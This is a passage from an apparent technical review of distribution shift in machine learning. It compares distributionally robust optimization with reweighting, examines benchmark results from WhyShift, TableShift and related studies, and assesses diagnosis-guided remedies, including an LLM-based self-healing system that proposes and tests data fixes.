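For a linear model with coefficients β, the worst loss over all the relations that fit the data is

$$\gamma'\big(C+\|\beta_{\text{new}}\|\big)^2+\text{terms that do not depend on } \gamma'$$

Here γ′ is the strength of the shift in the new directions, and β_new contains the model's coefficients in those directions. C is the largest plausible size of the true coefficients that the training data cannot reveal. If a model ignores the new directions, its worst-case loss still grows by C² for each unit of γ′. With C = 1, a coefficient of 0.5 raises this rate from 1 to 2.25. The best robust model therefore ignores the inputs in those directions when the new shift is large.

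The paper compares this optimum with ordinary least squares and with anchor regression, which protects a model against stronger versions of shifts that occurred in training. Anchor regression works well when the target shifts in those directions. If the shift is entirely in new directions, its worst-case loss grows at the same rate as ordinary least squares'. Kostin and colleagues found a similar pattern in gene-expression data, where the environments differed in which gene the experimenters had disabled. Methods such as anchor regression did best when the test data involved the same disabled gene as the training data. They fell further behind as the share of test data with a different disabled gene increased.

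In this model, engineers can get the direction and size of the shift from unlabeled target inputs and use them to set the ambiguity set. Unlabeled target inputs cannot reduce C, which requires either target labels or another environment in which the same inputs have shifted.

### Choosing between reweighting and DRO

Reweighting works well when the diagnosis is correct and engineers can estimate the weights. In a simulated covariate shift, Cai, Jiang and Li built prediction intervals that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time. With four inputs, the intervals contained it 55% of the time without reweighting and 81% of the time with weights from a domain classifier. With eight inputs, the figures were 42% and 83%. With two inputs, reweighting made no difference, because the unweighted intervals already had 78% coverage. Cai, Jiang and Li also prove that errors in the weights can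 move coverage away from its intended level by at most the distance between the true target distribution and the one the weights imply, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

If engineers can assign a probability to each possible target, reweighting the training data to match the average target gives the lowest expected loss, so uncertainty about the target does not by itself justify DRO. This is because a model's loss averaged over the possible targets equals its loss on the average of those targets. In the worked example, suppose every share of group B between 20% and 40% is equally likely. Reweighting to 30% has an expected excess risk of 0.003, compared with 0.013 for DRO over the same range.

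DRO is worth considering when a bad outcome matters more than the average, or when nobody can assign the probabilities. The first section compared a model that had losses of 0.10 on group A and 0.60 on group B with one that had 0.20 and 0.25. Suppose B's share will be either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. Reweighting to the average share of 20% selects the first model, whose expected loss is 0.20 instead of 0.21. But if the share is 35%, that model's loss is 0.275, compared with 0.218 for the second. DRO over the two shares selects the second model because its worst-case loss is much lower, even though its average loss is slightly higher. This trade-off is more likely to suit a hospital model that warns of sepsis than a shop model that recommends shoes.

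If the cause is uncertain, the ambiguity set should contain the targets implied by each plausible diagnosis. In the worked example, the two candidates are a 30% share for group B and a group B mean of −1. DRO over both predicts 0.25. Excluding noise, its worst-case loss is 0.2125, compared with 0.25 for both ERM and reweighting to 30%. If the two diagnoses are equally likely, however, ERM's prediction of 0.1 has the lowest expected loss. Collecting a few labels from group B may be better than relying on any of these predictions. The group's mean is 1 under one diagnosis and −1 under the other, so if outcomes within the group have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four new labels would identify the correct diagnosis about 98% of the time.

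## Benchmarks of robust training across types of shift

A benchmark trains many models on the same source data and tests them on the same target data. In most benchmarks, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does not consistently outperform ordinary training (ERM). Its gains are clearest when the target data contains the same groups as the training data but in different proportions.

### How often the relation between inputs and outcomes changes

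*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built from tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as census returns). The August 2025 version includes 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. The experiments covered 90,000 configurations, each pairing one method with one choice of settings. Concept shift was the most common kind of shift, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

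The 2023 conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to divide each drop in accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X) (concept shift). It found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The paper is inconsistent about how often concept shift caused most of the drop, giving 80% in one place and 87.2% in another.

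Neither figure describes shifts in general, because the researchers counted only pairs with large drops and compared mostly different states or cities. A deployed model more often faces changes over time in one place. The researchers closely examined only one comparison between years, in which models predicted public insurance coverage in New York in 2010 and 2017. Concept shift explained only 13% of the drop in that case.

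Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tabular data because tables omit variables that affect the outcome. An income record contains no information about the local economy, for example, whereas a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it.

They also argue that older tabular benchmarks contained little concept shift. Their evidence is the relative regret, which compares a model f_P trained on the source with the best possible model for the target:

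$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_P(X),Y)]}{\min_f\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]}-1$$

If the source model is wrong on 30% of target cases and the best model is wrong on 20%, the relative regret is 50%. If both are wrong on 30%, the regret is zero, and the target is simply hard to predict. In five popular comparisons between demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, the regret was small, so no training method could have improved much on the source model.

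*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seems to contradict WhyShift on the main cause of lost accuracy. It compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy fell most where the outcome frequencies had changed most, with a correlation of about 0.7. The drop had no clear relation to the benchmark's measure of concept shift.

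The two benchmarks may disagree partly because they classify shifts differently. DISDE can attribute the effects of a label shift to P(Y|X), as it did in the earlier disease example, so WhyShift may classify some shifts as concept shifts when TableShift would classify them as label shifts.

TableShift also included methods designed for label shift, which often lowered accuracy on both source and target data. These methods worked without information about the new outcome frequencies and had to allow for many possibilities, so their results are not evidence against correcting a model's predictions once the new frequencies are known.

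### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

In some earlier image benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy, and the relationship was close to linear. Where this pattern holds, developers can choose the model that does best on held-out source data.

Under a covariate shift, an improvement on inputs that occur in both distributions helps in both, because the same predictions remain correct. Under a concept shift, a model that learned the old relation more accurately may do worse. Suppose that two models differ only on rare cases:

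| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common cases | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on rare cases | 60% | 80% |
| Source accuracy, with 20% rare cases | 84% | 88% |
| Target accuracy if half the cases are of the rare kind | 75% | 85% |
| Target accuracy if the outcomes of rare cases reverse | 80% | 76% |

Model B stays ahead after the covariate shift but falls behind after the concept shift. A covariate shift can also change the ranking, but only if the models have different strengths, for example if one is better on common inputs and the other on rare ones.

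The 2023 version of WhyShift measured this relationship for 22 methods with 200 configurations each. In the table below, R² measures how well a straight line fits the relation between source and target accuracy, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect fit).

| Prediction and shift | Accuracy drop, in points | Share due to P(Y given X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
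| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi ride duration, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The fit is good in the two settings where changes in the inputs (covariate shift) dominate and poor or moderate in the other five. It does not worsen steadily as the share due to concept shift rises, since the taxi data fit better than the accident data despite a larger share. The evidence for covariate shift comes from only two settings, one of which the researchers created by oversampling younger Californians in the source and older ones in the target.

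TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, but it pools all 15 tasks. Pooling can produce a high correlation because some tasks are easier than others. If every model scores about 90% on one task and 65% on another, in both source and target, the pooled correlation is high, but source accuracy may not help in choosing among the models for either task. WhyShift computes R² across models within a single source-target pair, which is closer to the choice an engineer faces.

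### Model class and tuning matter more than the ambiguity set

The strongest competitors to robust methods on tabular data are tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many small decision trees. In TableShift, no method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The robust methods tended to narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but mainly by lowering source accuracy. A model that scores 76% on the source and 74% on the target has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 75%, but it is less accurate on both.

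DRO is designed to improve performance on the worst-off group. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt tested whether it beats other methods on that measure, using 17 types of model, 8 datasets and more than 340,000 configurations. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex, and recorded the lowest accuracy in any group.

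Tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fairness methods, except that a version of DRO that discounts outliers did better on one income dataset and a fairness method did better on a crime dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the DRO methods both overall and in the worst-off group. The trees also needed less tuning and took less compute to train.

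These comparisons change both the model type and the training objective. The DRO methods trained neural networks because their algorithms need a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, unlike that of a standard decision tree. The results are a good reason to try trees first on tabular data, but they do not show that a robust objective is useless for a given type of model.

*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (2024), by WhyShift coauthor Namkoong, separates these factors in an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. It estimates the effects of model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), type of distance, radius, kind of shift and method of choosing settings. Model class had the largest effect. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent and depended on which outcome the models predicted. Later versions of WhyShift also conclude that model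 class and tuning affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

A possible reason is that the distributions DRO optimizes for do not resemble real targets. Namkoong describes a test in which the researchers trained tree ensembles on the artificial worst-case population from DRO with a KL ball. Accuracy improved in the worst of 50 target states but fell considerably overall. If the artificial population had resembled most real states, training on it should have helped in most of them.

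Such a population can be unrealistic. In the earlier disease example, the KL ball allowed a rule's error rate to rise from 20% to 59%. If 80% of every kind of person have the outcome that the model predicts, a ball of that size includes a population in which only 41% of every kind have it. Two real states are unlikely to differ so much that the usual outcome reverses for every kind of person.

Without information about the target, researchers have little basis for choosing a radius and must search for one. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) lists 117 radii, from 0.0001 to 0.99, for DRO with a KL ball. The paper compares 2,550 source-target pairs for each of three census outcomes.

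Target labels can guide this search. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, the 2023 version of WhyShift compared four ways of choosing a configuration. Three used only source data and selected for average accuracy, small differences between subgroups, or accuracy in the worst subgroup, and these gave similar results. The fourth selected for average accuracy on target data and substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles.

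A few hundred labels may be enough to avoid the worst configurations. With 500 labeled target cases, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a configuration that is 10 points worse but not to rank configurations that differ by 1 point. Selecting configurations this way does not require knowing the cause of the shift, and it benefited tree ensembles as well as DRO.

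### Methods that assume a particular kind of shift

Results on images are more encouraging. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021). They created three kinds of shift by changing how often different values of an image attribute, such as color, appeared in the training data. In the first, the attribute was linked to the label in the training data but not in the target data. In the second, some values of the attribute were rare in the training data, and in the third they were absent.

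Several methods improved on ERM, but the best method depended on the shift:

- When an attribute had a misleading link to the label, CycleGAN did best. This neural network redraws training images with a different attribute, such as the same shape in another color.
- When some values were rare, the best approach was pretraining, which means training the model first on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.
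- When some values were absent, pretraining and standard image augmentation (random changes such as cropping and flipping) had the best rankings overall.

Even these patterns had exceptions. Augmentation or DANN, rather than pretraining, did best on tissue images from an unseen hospital, although DANN failed in Cai and colleagues' satellite case. Random color changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on the tissue images.

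Most of the improvements came from new information, such as other photographs or knowledge of how images can vary. Few of the 19 methods reweight difficult training cases as DRO does, so the study is only indirect evidence about DRO. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can select the best method in advance from the dataset alone. They also say it is unclear how to identify the precise shift in a given application, which is what a diagnosis is meant to do. If engineers knew that an attribute had a misleading link to the label, for example, the results would favor redrawing images with that attribute changed.

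Causal methods are based on the theory that if a model uses all the direct causes of an outcome and nothing else, its predictions should remain valid when other parts of the system change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested this on many tabular datasets and found no practical way to use causal techniques to improve accuracy in new domains. The paper concludes that real tabular data are unlikely to satisfy the theory's assumptions, but does not dispute the theory itself.

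The assumptions can fail when a cause is not recorded. In the earlier example, an unrecorded exposure became more common, and the true disease rate rose from 20% to 40%. A model that uses only the recorded causes still predicts 20%, because none of them has changed.

Now suppose that 90% of exposed patients and 10% of the others have a harmless marker in their blood. The marker doesn't cause the disease, so a causal method would discard it. A model trained on the old data with the marker would predict an average risk of about 31% in the new population. That prediction would still be too low, but including the marker would remove about half of the error.

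### Gains from robust adaptation of tabular foundation models

A favorable result from October 2026 concerns tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables. These models take a new dataset's labeled examples as context and predict new cases without further training. One of them, TabPFN, gives each labeled example an attention weight for each new case. The predicted probability of an outcome is the total weight of the examples with that outcome.

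Tabular foundation models, which predict a new case by attending to training examples, can fail for small groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) simulated training data with two groups of 45% each and two of 5% each. For a typical case from a small group, only 23% of the attention went to examples from the same group, and most of the rest went to examples unlike the new case.

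The method adjusts only the 8,320 parameters that control these weights, or 0.016% of the network's total. It has no group labels, so it clusters the training cases within each outcome, treats the clusters as groups, and then applies group DRO. In the simulation, attention from small-group cases to their own group rose to 56%.

| Test | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Mean group accuracy before | Mean group accuracy after |
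|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tabular datasets | 47.9% | 72.6% | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Income, training and testing in the same state | 66.8% | 71.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Income, testing in a different state | 64.2% | 68.3% | 78.2% | 78.5% |

Kim and colleagues also trained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3% on the five datasets. The improvement therefore came from the robust objective rather than from additional training or a better type of model. The earlier comparisons between DRO networks and tree ensembles could not isolate the effect of the objective.

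The choice of metric, worst-group accuracy, partly explains the size of the gain. Each group combines an attribute with an outcome, such as women with high incomes. A model that seldom predicts a rare outcome does badly in every group with that outcome. Predicting it more often raises worst-group accuracy, and engineers might get part of the same gain by lowering the model's decision threshold.

Mean group accuracy also counts every group equally, whatever its size. Suppose an ordinary model is right for 95% of cases in the large groups and 45% in the small ones, while a robust model is right for 82% and 76%. The robust model has the higher mean, 79% against 70%. But if the small groups make up 10% of the target, the ordinary model is right for 90% of all cases and the robust one for about 81%.

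The method can also lower worst-group accuracy, the measure it is meant to improve. On income data from Massachusetts, the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, and adaptation with group DRO reduced it to 70.9%. When Kim and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on Massachusetts data and tested on Michigan data, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.9% to 66.4%.

The tests by Kim and colleagues suit DRO better than those in WhyShift. Their five main datasets test changes in the proportions of groups in the training data, which is what group DRO is designed for. Many of WhyShift's targets have a different relation between inputs and outcomes, which may not match any mixture of the training groups. Kim and colleagues also give every group equal weight in their scores, whereas WhyShift's main results use average accuracy on a real target. The smaller gains on income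 data from different states suggest that both the shift and the dataset affect how much DRO helps.

### Robust methods tested without a diagnosis

TableShift gives its methods no information about the target, not even unlabeled inputs. WhyShift diagnoses its source-target pairs, but uses the diagnosis to interpret the results, not to construct the ambiguity sets. Each DRO method in the main comparison therefore has the same choice of sets for a covariate shift as for a concept shift. Kim and colleagues infer groups from the training data, without evidence about which groups will become more common.

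These benchmarks test robust training as a general precaution. They are good evidence against using a generic divergence ball as the default for tabular data. They are much weaker evidence about an ambiguity set built from a correct diagnosis, which could exclude most of the unrealistic populations that DRO would otherwise include.

Namkoong describes two experiments that come closer to testing such a set. In one, DRO was restricted to shifts in the inputs whose distributions differed most between age groups. The other concerned insurance coverage in Nebraska and Louisiana. The researchers had found that the relation between income and coverage had changed most, so they restricted DRO to shifts in selected inputs and the outcome. In both experiments, performance varied greatly with the choice of variables. A diagnosis could therefore make a large difference to performance, but an error in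 it could remove the benefit.

A fair test of a diagnosis must also give ordinary training the target data that the diagnosis used. In the comparison between California and Puerto Rico, target labels improved tree ensembles without any diagnosis. If a DRO model guided by a diagnosis beats an ordinary model trained without target labels, the advantage may come from the labels alone.

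## Experiments in which a diagnosis chose the remedy

A diagnosis is worth making if it leads engineers to a better remedy than they would have chosen without it. The most direct test applies the same remedy twice, once guided by the diagnosis and once without it, using the same amount of new data each time. Comparing the repaired model only with the unrepaired one gives weaker evidence, because the new data might have helped no matter where engineers collected them. Cai and colleagues use this weaker comparison in their census cases. A test is also more convincing if it measures how much harm a wrong diagnosis does, and if the shift is real, because experimenters who introduce a fault themselves already know which remedy will fix it.

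### Finding the people for whom the relation changed

DISDE estimates how much of a performance drop comes from a change in P(Y|X), but does not identify which cases the change affects. WhyShift includes a procedure that searches for those cases. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the model on 20,000 people in California and applied it in Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000 post-deployment cases.

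The procedure starts with DISDE's domain classifier and its estimate π(x) of the probability that a case comes from the target. If α is the share of target cases in the pooled data, source and target cases receive the weights

$$w_P(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))},\qquad w_Q(x)=\frac{1-\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))}$$

When α is one half, these weights are proportional to the simpler ones in the earlier DISDE example. With 20,000 source cases and 4,000 target cases, α is one sixth. An input equally common in the source and target data then has a π of one sixth because the pool contains fewer target cases, and the denominator corrects for this.

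The next step trains two models to estimate the probability of a high income, f_P on the weighted source cases and f_Q on the weighted target cases. The difference |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| estimates how much that probability changes between the two places for people with the same recorded inputs. A shallow decision tree then learns to predict this difference. Each leaf of the tree is a group defined by a few rules, and the procedure returns the groups whose difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

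An ordinary decision tree suits this task because of how it splits the data. If D is the difference between the two models, its variance has two parts for any split:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(D\mid\text{side})\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[D\mid\text{side}]\big)$$

A standard tree minimizes the first part, the variance within each side. Because the total is the same for every split, this also maximizes the second part, which measures how far apart the two sides' average differences are. Suppose D is 40 percentage points for a tenth of the population and 10 points for everyone else. The second part is 81 if a split isolates that tenth, but only 9 if the split puts the tenth in one half of the population, along with people whose D is 10 points.

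For California and Puerto Rico, the procedure with XGBoost models found a region of college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law or education. With neural networks, it found a region of college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35 hours a week, with no restriction on occupation. The two regions overlap, but an analyst who saw only the second would have had less reason to look for a cause related to particular professions.

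When target labels are scarce, the estimate of f_Q is the least reliable part of the procedure. Suppose that half the people in a group have high incomes in both places, so there is no shift. An estimate from 20 target cases will typically be wrong by about 11 percentage points, and because the procedure uses the absolute difference, an error in either direction looks like a shift. The procedure selects the groups with the largest differences, so it tends to pick those with large errors. Liu and colleagues found that boosted trees easily overfitted small target samples, and used a random forest instead.

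They also suggest a version that does not need f_Q. It looks for groups of target cases in which the outcome is far from the source model's prediction, as measured by |Y − f_P(X)|. This needs fewer target labels, but it can mistake noise for a shift. In a group where the chance of a high income is 50% in both the source and the target, |Y − f_P(X)| averages 0.5. In a group where the chance has fallen from 90% to 60%, it averages 0.42, so the tree would rank the unchanged group above the changed one.

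### Labeling people inside the region

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the region helped them decide whose outcomes to label. They drew 250 people from Puerto Rico, either at random from the whole target or only from the XGBoost region, and added them with their labels to the 20,000 Californians. They retrained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost on each combined dataset. Each model kept the settings that had worked best on held-out Californian data.

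Labels from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than random labels did. The advantage also appeared when the researchers added 100, 200 or 300 people. They call the result preliminary, but it is the closest match in WhyShift to the test described above. Both conditions used the same remedy and the same number of added labels, so only the diagnosis differed. The shift was also a real difference between two places.

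To see why concentrated labels can help, suppose that the region contains 4% of people in each place, and that 55% of these people have high incomes in California but only 15% in Puerto Rico. The source data then include 800 Californians from the region, and a model trained on them predicts a high income for everyone in the region.

| Added data | Target cases in the region | Estimated share with high incomes | Prediction |
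|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55% | High |
| 250 random people | 10 | 54.5% | High |
| 250 people from the region | 250 | 45.5% | Low |

The changed prediction would be right for 85% of the region's residents in Puerto Rico, up from 15%. Because the region contains 4% of the population, overall accuracy would rise by only 2.8 percentage points. Even a correct diagnosis of a small region can therefore improve overall accuracy only slightly.

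Concentrated labels do not always change the prediction. If 40% of the region's residents in Puerto Rico had high incomes, the combined estimate would be 51.4%, and the model would still predict a high income for all of them, because the 800 Californians outnumber the 250 new cases. Giving target cases more weight would correct this, but a comparison between diagnosed and random labels also does not determine how large that weight should be.

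The comparison also doesn't count the labels used for the diagnosis. The 4,000 cases available for finding the region are 16 times as many as the 250 that the researchers then added. Engineers with that many labels could train on all of them and might not need a region. The procedure would be more useful if engineers could locate the region with a small pilot sample before a larger labeling effort, but f_Q is least reliable when the sample is small.

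Active learning is another possible competitor. In active learning, a program selects the cases whose labels are likely to be most informative, such as those where the current model's predictions are least certain. Liu and colleagues discuss it as related work and argue that its methods for shifted data usually assume a restricted kind of shift, such as a covariate shift. Their experiment compares the region only with random sampling, so it does not show whether finding a region is better than a simpler rule for choosing cases.

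Liu and colleagues warn that targeted labeling can also raise privacy concerns, because it involves collecting more data about people in a region of strong concept shift, who may belong to a marginalized group.

### Adding English proficiency to the income model

The researchers also used the region to identify a possible missing feature, English proficiency. Many of the region's occupations depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language of Puerto Rico. The researchers returned to the US census survey and added each person's English proficiency to the model's nine inputs, without adding any training data from Puerto Rico.

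In the paper's charts, XGBoost's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only from 81.4% to 81.5% in California. These figures imply that the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 9.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The captions give slightly larger drops, of 10.3 and 2.1 points. Engineers who selected features by their accuracy on source data would have had almost no reason to include this one.

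A feature can matter so much more in the target if including it turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. Suppose that, among college-educated professionals, 70% of fluent English speakers and 30% of other people have high incomes, wherever they live. If 95% are fluent in California and 20% in Puerto Rico, the overall shares with high incomes are 68% and 38%. The relation between inputs and income then seems to change between the two places if the language feature is left out, but including it shows that only the share of fluent speakers changes.

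| Share fluent in English | Accuracy without the feature | Accuracy with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in the California example | 68% | 70% |
| 20%, as in the Puerto Rico example | 38% | 70% |
| 99% | 69.6% | 70% |

The last row suggests why the remedy had no significant benefit when Liu and colleagues applied the Californian model in South Dakota. If almost everyone in the target population speaks English fluently, a language feature can correct little. This case is a rough test of a wrong diagnosis, because the researchers had chosen the remedy for a different shift. The mistake mainly wasted the effort of collecting a feature that did not help. Retraining on corrupted labels is a much more serious mistake, because it can make a working model worse.

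The success in Puerto Rico does not prove that language caused the shift. Californians with limited English have lower incomes for many reasons, and a model trained on their records predicts lower incomes for similar people elsewhere. If incomes in Puerto Rico are lower because of its local economy, the model's predictions there will improve even though the language explanation is wrong. This may not matter to engineers who only need better predictions, but it does matter if they expect the remedy to keep working after the economy changes.

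It is also unclear how much the region-finding procedure contributed. Liu and colleagues say they chose the feature from prior knowledge of the two places' official languages, and somebody with that knowledge could have suggested it without finding the region first. The paper, which describes the case study as a heuristic illustration and not a rigorous analysis, does not compare this remedy with adding other questions from the same survey without a diagnosis. That survey supplied 21 inputs for another of WhyShift's prediction tasks.

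An earlier version of the paper gives the accuracy of 22 training methods on the same transfer without the new feature. The table below combines some of Liu and colleagues' results with the accuracy of the improved model and of a constant prediction:

| Method | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | 68.9% |
| Neural network, DRO with a chi-squared ball | 73.2% |
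| Logistic regression | 73.2% |
| Best of the 22 methods, a fairness method | 73.6% |
| XGBoost with English proficiency | 79.7% |
| Predicting a low income for everyone | 89.4% |

DRO improved on ordinary training of a neural network by about 4 points, although both results had standard deviations of more than 2 points. Simple logistic regression did equally well. No change in training method helped nearly as much as the new feature, which improved the target performance of all 22 methods, including those that used DRO. Adding a missing feature can therefore complement a robust objective.

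The last row shows that accuracy is a poor measure of success in this comparison. In Puerto Rico, 89.4% of the people in the dataset earn less than the threshold, compared with 58.9% in California. A model that predicted a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico would have been more accurate than any of the trained models, but useless for identifying people with high incomes. Any change that made the model predict fewer high incomes might also have raised its accuracy.

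A simple recalibration would have been an informative competitor. Under a label shift, the change in outcome frequencies multiplies the odds of a high income by

$$\frac{0.106/0.894}{0.411/0.589}\approx0.17$$

A predicted probability of 70% would fall to about 28%, and the model would predict a high income only for people whose original probability exceeded about 85%. Estimating the new frequency takes few labels, since 100 random cases would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This correction would not be exact if the relation had changed in other ways, but it would show how much of the improvement required knowledge of language.

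### Limiting DRO to the variables that shifted

In the third intervention, the pair of experiments mentioned in the previous section, Namkoong and coauthors limited DRO to variables that had shifted. Both experiments used support vector machines, classifiers that separate outcomes by as wide a margin as possible. In the age experiment, the source contained people under 25 and the target contained older people. The researchers ranked the inputs to an income model by how much their distributions differed among age groups. They let DRO vary only the highest-ranked input, then the two highest, and so on. They scored each model by its accuracy in the age group where it did worst.

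Performance depended heavily on the choice of variables, both here and in the insurance coverage experiment. Namkoong does not claim that the variables with the largest shifts gave the best model.

A large shift may do a model little harm. Suppose that the distribution of marital status changes greatly between age groups but hardly affects prediction errors, while a small change in working hours causes many errors. Training the model to be robust only to shifts in marital status would leave it vulnerable to the shift in working hours. An attribution method that measures changes in loss would be a better guide, although it would need target labels.

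Even when the diagnosis is correct, the choice of ambiguity set limits how much robust training can help. Marginal DRO only reweights existing cases, so if the training data include only people under 25, it can prepare a model for an older population only through other inputs, for example by giving more weight to young people who work full time. Wasserstein DRO, also tested in the age experiment, can include older people, but the training data still don't show how income depends on age outside the observed range.

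Nine inputs have 511 nonempty subsets, but adding inputs in ranked order leaves only nine to try. If results vary greatly among those nine, engineers still need a way to choose a model. They could use labels from the target, but those labels would also help an ordinary model, as they did in WhyShift's earlier comparison of selection rules. The experiments show that the choice of variables affects DRO's results, but they don't yet show that engineers can rely on a diagnosis to make that choice.

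### Automating the diagnosis with a language model

In WhyShift's case studies, people interpreted each diagnosis and chose the remedy. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) automates the whole process. Its system, H-LLM, connects a drift detector to GPT-4, a language model since replaced by much stronger ones. When the detector raises an alarm, a program summarizes the data from before and after the change. GPT-4 uses this summary to suggest possible causes, with evidence and a confidence score for each. In one diagnosis, GPT-4 cites negative insulin values, which are impossible, as evidence of a data-entry error.

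GPT-4 then proposes remedies, such as deleting records with implausible values, and a program applies them to copies of the model. The system evaluates each copy on a backtesting window, a labeled sample from after the shift. It adopts the best remedy only if that copy performs better than the unchanged model. GPT-4 does not need to identify the cause with certainty, because the system can reject remedies that do not work.

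The paper also gives a mathematical definition of a good diagnosis. Let ζ(z) be the probability that the system assigns to cause z, and let R_z be the average loss after applying the remedies it would choose if it were certain of that cause. The paper assumes that the system first draws one cause at random from ζ and then chooses a remedy for it, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_z \zeta(z)R_z$$

Suppose the remedies for a data fault give a loss of 0.2 and those for a concept shift give a loss of 0.3. A diagnosis that assigns each cause a probability of one half then has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for a diagnosis that is certain of the data fault. Because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest value, some certain diagnosis always has an expected loss at least as low as that of any uncertain one.

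This theorem is narrower than it sounds because it defines the optimal diagnosis by the results of its remedies, so a false explanation can be optimal if it leads to the best repair. The assumption also excludes remedies that the system chooses because they work tolerably under several causes. In the earlier worked example with two possible shifts, DRO over both produced a compromise that neither diagnosis alone would recommend. A system that must commit to one cause before it chooses a remedy cannot deliberately choose such a compromise.

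### Self-healing experiments with planted faults

Rauba and colleagues tested H-LLM on simulated records for predicting diabetes. At a chosen moment, they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and corrupted some input values. The old model's accuracy fell below 50%, so retraining was necessary, but the corrupted values interfered with it.

The standard competitors were to leave the model alone, retrain it on the latest batch, retrain it on a sliding window of recent batches, or combine old and new models in an ensemble. H-LLM removed records that it judged to be corrupt and then retrained. With corruption in three columns, the results were:

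| Share of values corrupted in each column | Best standard method | H-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 95% |
| 5% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% | 62% | 70% |
| 30% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 52% | 52% |

The advantage was large when corruption was rare but disappeared when it was common. Part of the reason may be that fewer intact records remained. If errors occur independently in the three columns, 86% of records are intact when 5% of values are corrupt, but only 34% when 30% are. Removing corrupt training records also does not help the model predict the outcome for a new patient whose record is corrupt.

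These results show that cleaning the data before retraining can be much better than retraining on everything, but not that a diagnosis was necessary, because none of the four competitors cleaned its data. One of GPT-4's proposed filters removes patients older than about 188 years, and another removes those with a body mass index above about 94. Many data pipelines already contain fixed rules against impossible values. Including a competitor that applied such rules before every retraining would have tested the same remedy without a diagnosis.

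H-LLM used the backtesting window, a representative sample of the new distribution, both to select a remedy and as additional training data. The other methods retrained on recent batches without this sample, so some of H-LLM's improvement may have come from the extra data.

A second set of experiments used five public datasets. The researchers multiplied several input columns by a constant and assumed that new outcome labels would arrive late. H-LLM identified the altered columns and converted them back. With five altered columns, its accuracy was 70% on poker hands, compared with 49% for the best competing method, and 73% on types of forest, compared with 52%. Its lead was smaller on electricity prices (72% compared with 66%), weather (66% compared with 58%) and airline delays (56% compared with 54%).

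Here too, an untested blind remedy might have worked. Many models use standardized inputs, meaning that a program subtracts each column's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. If a fault multiplies a whole column by a positive constant τ, standardizing with the new mean and deviation cancels the fault:

$$\frac{\tau x-\tau\mu}{\tau\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Routine restandardization would therefore have repaired these columns without anyone knowing which ones were faulty. Like DataFix's corrections, it would do harm if the change were real, for example if a hospital's patients had become ten years older on average. A diagnosis is valuable when both faults and real changes occur and somebody must tell them apart, but these five datasets contained only the planted fault.

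### What the diagnosis and the testing contributed

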